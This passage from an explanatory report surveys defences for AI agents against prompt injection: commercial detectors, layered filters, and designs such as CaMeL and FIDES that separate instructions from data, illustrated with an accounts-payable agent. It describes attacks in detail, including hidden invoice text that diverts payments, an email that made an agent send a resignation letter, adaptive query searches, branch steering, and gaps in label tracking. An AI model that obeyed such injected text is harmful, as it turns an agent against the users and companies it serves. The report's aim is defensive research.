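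The attacks were also fixed in advance, and at least one contained a phrase that the input layer searches for. GPT-4o-mini both judged actions inside SafeHarness and scored the final results, so an action it wrongly judged safe could pass the defence and then be counted as safe.

It is uncertain how much the controls hinder legitimate work. SafeHarness reduced task completion from 86.5% to 77.9% in the design with a critic, and by about a percentage point or less in the other two. But a task counted as completed if the agent gave any meaningful response, which can include a refusal. The tools were also simulated, which makes recovery look easier than it would be in accounts payable, where software can't recall a payment from another bank the way it can restore a file.

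### Tests of commercial products

There appears to be no sound independent comparison of commercial products for protecting agents. Vendors' advertised detection rates come from their own tests, and Agent Security Index's laboratory results for several leading products are still pending. Hackett and colleagues included Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield in their tests of altered characters, but several of the researchers work for a competing vendor.

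Nasr and colleagues' results for Model Armor come closest to a sound test of a commercial product. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells Model Armor, so they had no obvious commercial reason to make it look weak. They tested it against both a fixed attack and an adaptive one. They did not report a separate false positive rate, but they measured how much ordinary work the agent completed, which fell from 74% to 59% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Model Armor reduced the fixed attack's success only from 30% to 28%. Google may have improved the product since 2025, and one product can't represent the market.

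A buyer can learn more from a trial on its own agent, with the product switched on and off. The trial needs harmless documents from the company's own files as well as attacks, and at least some of the attackers should know which product they face. It also has to be large enough. If a product misses none of *n* randomly chosen attacks, the buyer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 1% only when

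$$0.99^n \leq 0.05$$

which requires 299 attacks. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless documents without a single alarm. Even a perfect score applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and an adaptive attacker will look for different ones. As Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can fail to break a defence but can't prove that the defence is robust.

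### The dispute over layers

The case for layered products doesn't depend on any layer being perfect, because each one can stop some attacks and many attackers won't try very hard. Nasr and colleagues accept this, describing detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks, though only as one part of a broader defence.

Layers can also increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a retrained version of Llama-3.3-70B, in combination with each outside defence. The median successful search needed 14 queries against the original Llama model, 37 against Meta-SecAlign and 93 against Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard. The success rate fell from 100% to 96% and then to 64%. But PIGuard reduced it to 61% on the original model, so combining PIGuard with the retrained model added queries without blocking more attacks.

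Extra queries matter most if someone notices them. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that a person investigates. If the chances are independent, an attacker who fails 92 times before succeeding would have a 99% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The company could also use the logs to trace which invoice began the attack and which notes or payments it affected.

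This advantage disappears if the attacker practises elsewhere. An attacker who can buy the same detector and use the same model can make the 92 mistakes in private and send the company only the version that worked. Judging by the replay results, such an attack might work again about two times in three. A company can make practice harder by keeping its prompts, thresholds and choice of products secret, but it shouldn't rely on this, since the search beat MELON most of the time without using any information about how MELON worked.

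Critics reply that a determined attacker needs only one route through all the layers. EchoLeak, for example, got past all of Copilot's defences with a single email. Nasr and colleagues also say that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem, and that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. They give no figures for this, so the size of any benefit from stacking remains unknown.

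OpenAI takes a position between these two. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which it published in December 2025, describes its defences for the agent in its Atlas browser. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the next sentence, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, OpenAI said it was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly could keep reducing the real-world risk.

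OpenAI uses an automated attacker for this work. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a case where the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained Atlas against such attacks. According to VentureBeat, the company acknowledged that even sophisticated defences can't offer deterministic guarantees.

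The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams because it shifts responsibility to users. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can fix a technical flaw in its product. While the flaw remains, The Decoder considers it hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents.

That objection is convincing for an agent protected only by learned judgements. Nasr and colleagues' median successful search took fewer than 100 queries against nearly every combination of model and defence, which is little effort compared with the value of a diverted payment. The objection is weaker if one of the layers is a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the invoice's wording, such as the invoice policy's ban on paying any account that isn't in the supplier's record. For the accounts-payable agent, one detector and that rule are likely to prevent more fraud than three detectors, because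 text that gets past one detector may well get past the others.

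## Designs that separate instructions from data

Several research designs apply the idea behind fixed rules, such as the ban on paying unknown accounts, to the whole agent. They assume that hostile text can fool any model that reads it, so they limit what a fooled model can do.

### Two models with different privileges

In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the clerk's request, plans the task and calls the tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the invoice and has no tools. It stores its findings in named variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing their contents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary software, called the orchestrator, inserts the real value when a tool runs. The privileged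 model could therefore tell the bank tool to pay `$account` without receiving the account number.

In this design, an invoice's hidden lines can't make the agent email the ledger, because only the quarantined model reads them and it can't send email. An attacker can still affect what goes into `$account` by tricking the quarantined model into returning a false account number, or by printing that number on the invoice.

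In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits Google DeepMind researchers with finding this gap. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the assistant takes Bob's address from a file of meeting notes. Anyone who can put text into the notes may be able to redirect the document. AgentSys's isolated workers also return values from text they have read, so they have the same weakness.

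### CaMeL on an invoice

The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL to close this gap by tracking where each value came from. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice that a supplier called Halden Paper emailed today. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. No model has read the email yet.

```
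email   = latest_email(supplier="Halden Paper")
invoice = quarantined_model("Extract number and total", email)
record  = supplier_record("Halden Paper")
pay(record.account, invoice.total, invoice.number)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the quarantined model only to fill in `invoice`.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from another keeps a link to it.
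4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a small function that examines the tags and allows or refuses the call. A refused call can go to the clerk for approval.

The tags for this program might look like this:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | Halden Paper | The company and Halden Paper |
| `invoice.total` | Halden Paper, through the quarantined model | The company and Halden Paper |
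| `record.account` | The company's supplier record | The accounts department and the bank |

A sensible policy for `pay` would require the account to come from the supplier record. If the privileged model had written a program that took the account from the invoice, the interpreter would refuse the payment. A policy for the email tool would keep the ledger inside the company by checking that every recipient is a permitted reader. The hidden lines can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read them. They can still change `invoice.total`, so the `pay` policy also needs to compare the total with a trusted price.

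CaMeL needs more detailed tool descriptions than an ordinary agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing that result, so every tool description must specify what the tool returns. AgentDojo's default descriptions don't, so researchers had to add this information before they could test CaMeL.

The policies can also block a lot of legitimate work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without policy checks, it completed 66.7% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% using either model. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the checks and in none with them.

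Those figures probably understate the value of the policies, which stopped only a handful of attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by nearly half. The attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones, which nobody had adapted to CaMeL. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the program would never contain, so the program's fixed structure was enough to stop the attack. An attacker who knew the design would try to supply a false value instead, and only a policy would stop that. The utility figures are also imprecise, because they come from 16 tasks repeated three times. In addition, Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system.

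### Information-flow control in FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Software labels data by origin and secrecy, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which applies this method to agents that choose one action at a time.

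Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**), and a secrecy label, public (**L**) or secret (**H**). When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination:

$$\mathbf{T}\sqcup\mathbf{U}=\mathbf{U},\qquad \mathbf{L}\sqcup\mathbf{H}=\mathbf{H}$$

The secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers, in which case only people on both lists may read data that combines two sources. For example, if the clerk, the director and the lawyer may read a contract, and the clerk, the director and the auditor may read the ledger, only the clerk and the director may read a summary of both.

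The model's context has a label too. If FIDES put an untrusted email into a trusted context, everything the model did next would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides the email in a variable, as in the two-model pattern. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted.

Before a consequential action, such as a payment, FIDES checks the label on the decision to call the tool, *ℓ*_f, and the labels on the arguments, *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ. Under the basic rule, the call can run only if

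$$\ell_f\sqcup\ell_1\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell_n=(\mathbf{T},\,\cdot\,)$$

where the dot means that any secrecy label is acceptable. One untrusted argument is enough to block the call. A company can relax the rule for chosen arguments, for example by accepting a message whose text is untrusted if its recipient is trusted. A separate rule for outgoing data requires every recipient to be a permitted reader. The accounts-payable agent would need a relaxed rule for the invoice total, which always comes from outside.

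FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then accept the answer even though it came from untrusted text, because an answer that short can't carry an instruction. This is reasonable when the question is whether an email contains a meeting request, but not when it is whether to pay an invoice, because an attacker who can change that answer can get the invoice paid.

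On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policies. None succeeded with the policies on, not counting a few that AgentDojo scored incorrectly. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The test therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but a company has to label its own data without a list of the attacks.

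The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent | Email and calendar | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same policies, but it completed 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. A better reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables more skilfully and doubled FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies. Both models are now old, so the shortfall against the unprotected agent may be smaller today.

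### What six design patterns forbid

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six design patterns for agents that resist prompt injection. In all six, untrusted input that an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Each pattern enforces this by preventing the agent from doing something that a general-purpose agent can normally do.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
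|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't read the results of its actions | Choose from the fixed list of actions, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | Outside text can't change which tools run | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't use tools or affect how other documents are read | Get a malicious file counted as an invoice |
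| Two models | The model with tools can't read outside text | Supply a false value |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Outside text can't change the program | Supply a false value, unless a policy checks it |
| Context minimisation | The user's wording can't influence the answer after software has turned the request into a query | Influence the query |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it relies on current language models. They recommend asking which narrower agents would still be useful. An accounts-payable agent is a good candidate because its work follows a few predictable steps. It could combine several patterns, with a separate quarantined model for each invoice and a fixed program for payment.

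### The same action in different contexts

These designs rely heavily on where data came from, but an outside source doesn't always make an instruction illegitimate. A clerk may want the agent to follow the payment terms in a supplier's contract. Siu and colleagues therefore define security as a relationship between an action and its context, which they write as

$$C_t=(p,\;Tr_{t-1},\;M_t,\;E_t,\;S_{auth,t},\;G)$$

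The prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* and the memory *M* are the same as in the description of the agent's loop. *E* is the state of the outside systems, *S*auth is the set of sources whose identity the system has verified, and *G* records which sources may access which others. The same command to delete a file is ordinary maintenance if a logged-in user asked for it and sabotage if the request came from a web page, so a filter that examines only the command can't tell the two apart.

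An action is secure in its context if it meets four conditions:

- **Task alignment:** the user's request is permitted, and the agent's steps so far serve it.
- **Action alignment:** this action serves the request.
- **Source authorisation:** every instruction behind the action came from a verified source, or the action serves the request anyway.
- **Data isolation:** every source of the data may send it to every destination.

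There is a flaw in how these conditions fit together. Suppose *A* means that the action serves the request and *V* means that all its instructions came from verified sources. The second and third conditions then reduce to

$$A\wedge(V\vee A)=A$$

so source authorisation never blocks anything that action alignment would allow. Siu and colleagues' own example conflicts with this. A recipe website tells a shopping agent which saved payment card to use. They class this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though buying the ingredients serves the request. The formula would permit it. It would also permit a payment to the new account on a supplier's invoice if a judge decided that the payment served the clerk's request. CaMeL's policies avoid the problem by requiring a trusted source for particular arguments, such as the account.

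The definition also assumes a perfect way to identify which inputs caused an action. Siu and colleagues present this as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. FIDES does so by treating everything in the context as having influenced the result.

### False text and documents that direct payments

None of these designs guarantees that the quarantined model's output is true. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary of the user's inbox. FIDES's policies allow this because the agent still makes the same tool calls and sends nothing to the wrong person. Similarly, an invoice could make the quarantined model falsely report that the charges match the contract, and the clerk might then approve the payment.

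Policies can also fail when the user tells the agent to obey a document. In the banking tasks, Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, resisted attacks in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers reported the same kind of failure and considered it outside the threats their system covers.

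Garby and colleagues see this as a limit of information-flow control in general. Software can establish that a payment instruction came from the file, but not whether the file's author was honest. The accounts-payable agent faces this problem every day because invoices are instructions to pay.

### Wrong policies and gaps in the tracking

CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain its security policies. Willison quotes its designers as acknowledging that users must do this, and he is nervous about any design that requires it of ordinary users. To include CaMeL in its tests, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) had to write policies for each of its actions and define trust labels for the fields of each tool's result. If a company mislabels the folder of scanned invoices as trusted, the interpreter will allow the payment to the thief.

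The guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). An instruction hidden in a tool's description goes directly to the privileged model, so these designs don't protect against poisoned MCP tools.

Even with correct policies, CaMeL's tracking can mislabel data. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program runs the line that changes it. They wrote a program that skips such a line when a bank balance is high. The variable then reveals that the balance is high but is still labelled public, so CaMeL allows an email that depends on it. They also found that inserting untrusted values into a longer string could make the result count as trusted.

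To exploit the first flaw, an attacker would have to get the privileged model to write an unusual program, and that model doesn't normally read the attacker's text. But the attacker could influence it indirectly through error messages. When a program fails, the privileged model receives an error message and tries again, and this retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. CaMeL censors the messages to limit the risk but offers no formal guarantee.

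Several 2026 systems try to make the tracking easier to verify. LLMbda, the language in which Randori runs, has computer-checked proofs that its interpreter passes labels on correctly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL, which checks policies as each tool is called, by verifying the program in advance. *SPA* (2026), designed for agents that keep data between requests, also checks a plan before running it. It labels each step by the data it uses and the conditions that led to it, and applies a policy to anything the agent displays. As with *Agenra*, none of this shows that the policy itself is right.

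### Tasks whose next step depends on outside text

A program written in advance suits a task whose steps are already known. If the clerk asks the agent to do whatever the director's email requests, no model can plan the steps without reading the email. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data in this way, compared with 10% or less in the other two workplaces. This helps explain why agents complete so many fewer banking tasks under strict policies.

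Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to make such tasks easier. They tell the planning model about the policies and labels so it can avoid opening untrusted variables unnecessarily. When it needs to open one, it can request a person's endorsement of the contents, which changes their label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

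With o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 compared with 36.8 across all successful tasks).

These comparisons measured how often the agent needed a person, but not whether that person would notice an attack. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that reviewers would stop malicious actions. Anthropic's study, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, makes that assumption doubtful. Endorsement also gives a mistake wider consequences because it applies to the whole variable, so a clerk who endorses an invoice after reading its visible text also endorses the hidden white text.

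Randori puts the endorsements in the program before the agent reads any outside content. This let it complete 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its policies were on. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsements, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Endorsements also made the two successful attacks possible, because the program had declared the file trustworthy before the attacker's text arrived.

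### Labels that spread

Information-flow control has another drawback even if nobody makes a mistake, which researchers call label creep. Labels pass to everything derived from the data, so restrictions accumulate as the agent works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *APPA* (2026) combines the labels of everything in a run by keeping only the readers that all the labels allow and the lowest level of trust, so each new document can tighten the restrictions but never loosen them.

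The accounts-payable agent would run into label creep almost immediately. In the CaMeL example, the clerk named Halden Paper, so the agent looked up the supplier's account using a trusted name. If the clerk instead asks the agent to process today's invoices, the supplier's name has to come from the email, which is untrusted. Under FIDES's rules, a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so the account would become untrusted even though it came from the company's own record, and the basic rule would block the payment.

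The company could write an exception for lookups in the supplier record. The invoice could then influence which approved supplier the agent pays, but it couldn't introduce a new account. That risk is probably acceptable if the policy also checks the amount and invoice number. But the company has to find each such case and decide what to allow.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent label creep. They varied the number and types of agents and the connections between them. Some arrangements lost less utility than others, but none could fully prevent the loss. They conclude that a system also needs a controlled way to remove labels.

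One way to reduce unnecessary labels is to estimate which inputs influenced a result and drop the labels of the rest. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the attacks in that test kept their labels. This approach is useful if the agent couldn't do its job otherwise, but it replaces a fixed rule with an estimate that an attacker may be able to influence. MemLineage has a similar risk when it uses a model to estimate how much one note influenced another.

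*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES's tracking with that of its own tool. FIDES flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases in which the outside data had not affected the action. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data had affected the action indirectly, by changing which steps the agent took. The paper's tool did much better, but its developers had also designed the test. Costa and colleagues had excluded indirect flows of secrets from FIDES's guarantee because blocking them would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

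### Agents that work through a screen

Policies are easiest to write when a tool has named arguments, such as a payee and an amount. A click by a computer-use agent, by contrast, might log in, delete a file or approve a payment, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL and FIDES, without their policies, to these agents. In the CaMeL version, the privileged model writes a plan covering the situations it expects, and a quarantined model reads the screen and reports which one has occurred. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

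Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure, measured on 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, counts the best of five attempts at each task. With only one attempt, the agent solved 28% of the tasks.

They also found a new attack, which they call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can trick the quarantined model into choosing a harmful branch. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of this attack. In another demonstration, small changes to an advertisement's pixels also deceived a second model checking the first.

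The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. The FIDES version uses more because it sends the planning model the full history at every step, while the CaMeL version plans once.

There is little evidence yet of how these designs perform in commercial use. The results for CaMeL, FIDES, PRUDENTIA and Randori all come from benchmarks. Google and Microsoft have published code for CaMeL and FIDES, and three of Foerster's co-authors work for AI Sequrity Company, which indicates commercial interest. A company that wants to try one of these designs on its accounts-payable agent should connect the agent to its bank through a payment interface rather than the bank's website, so that a policy can check the account number before any money moves.
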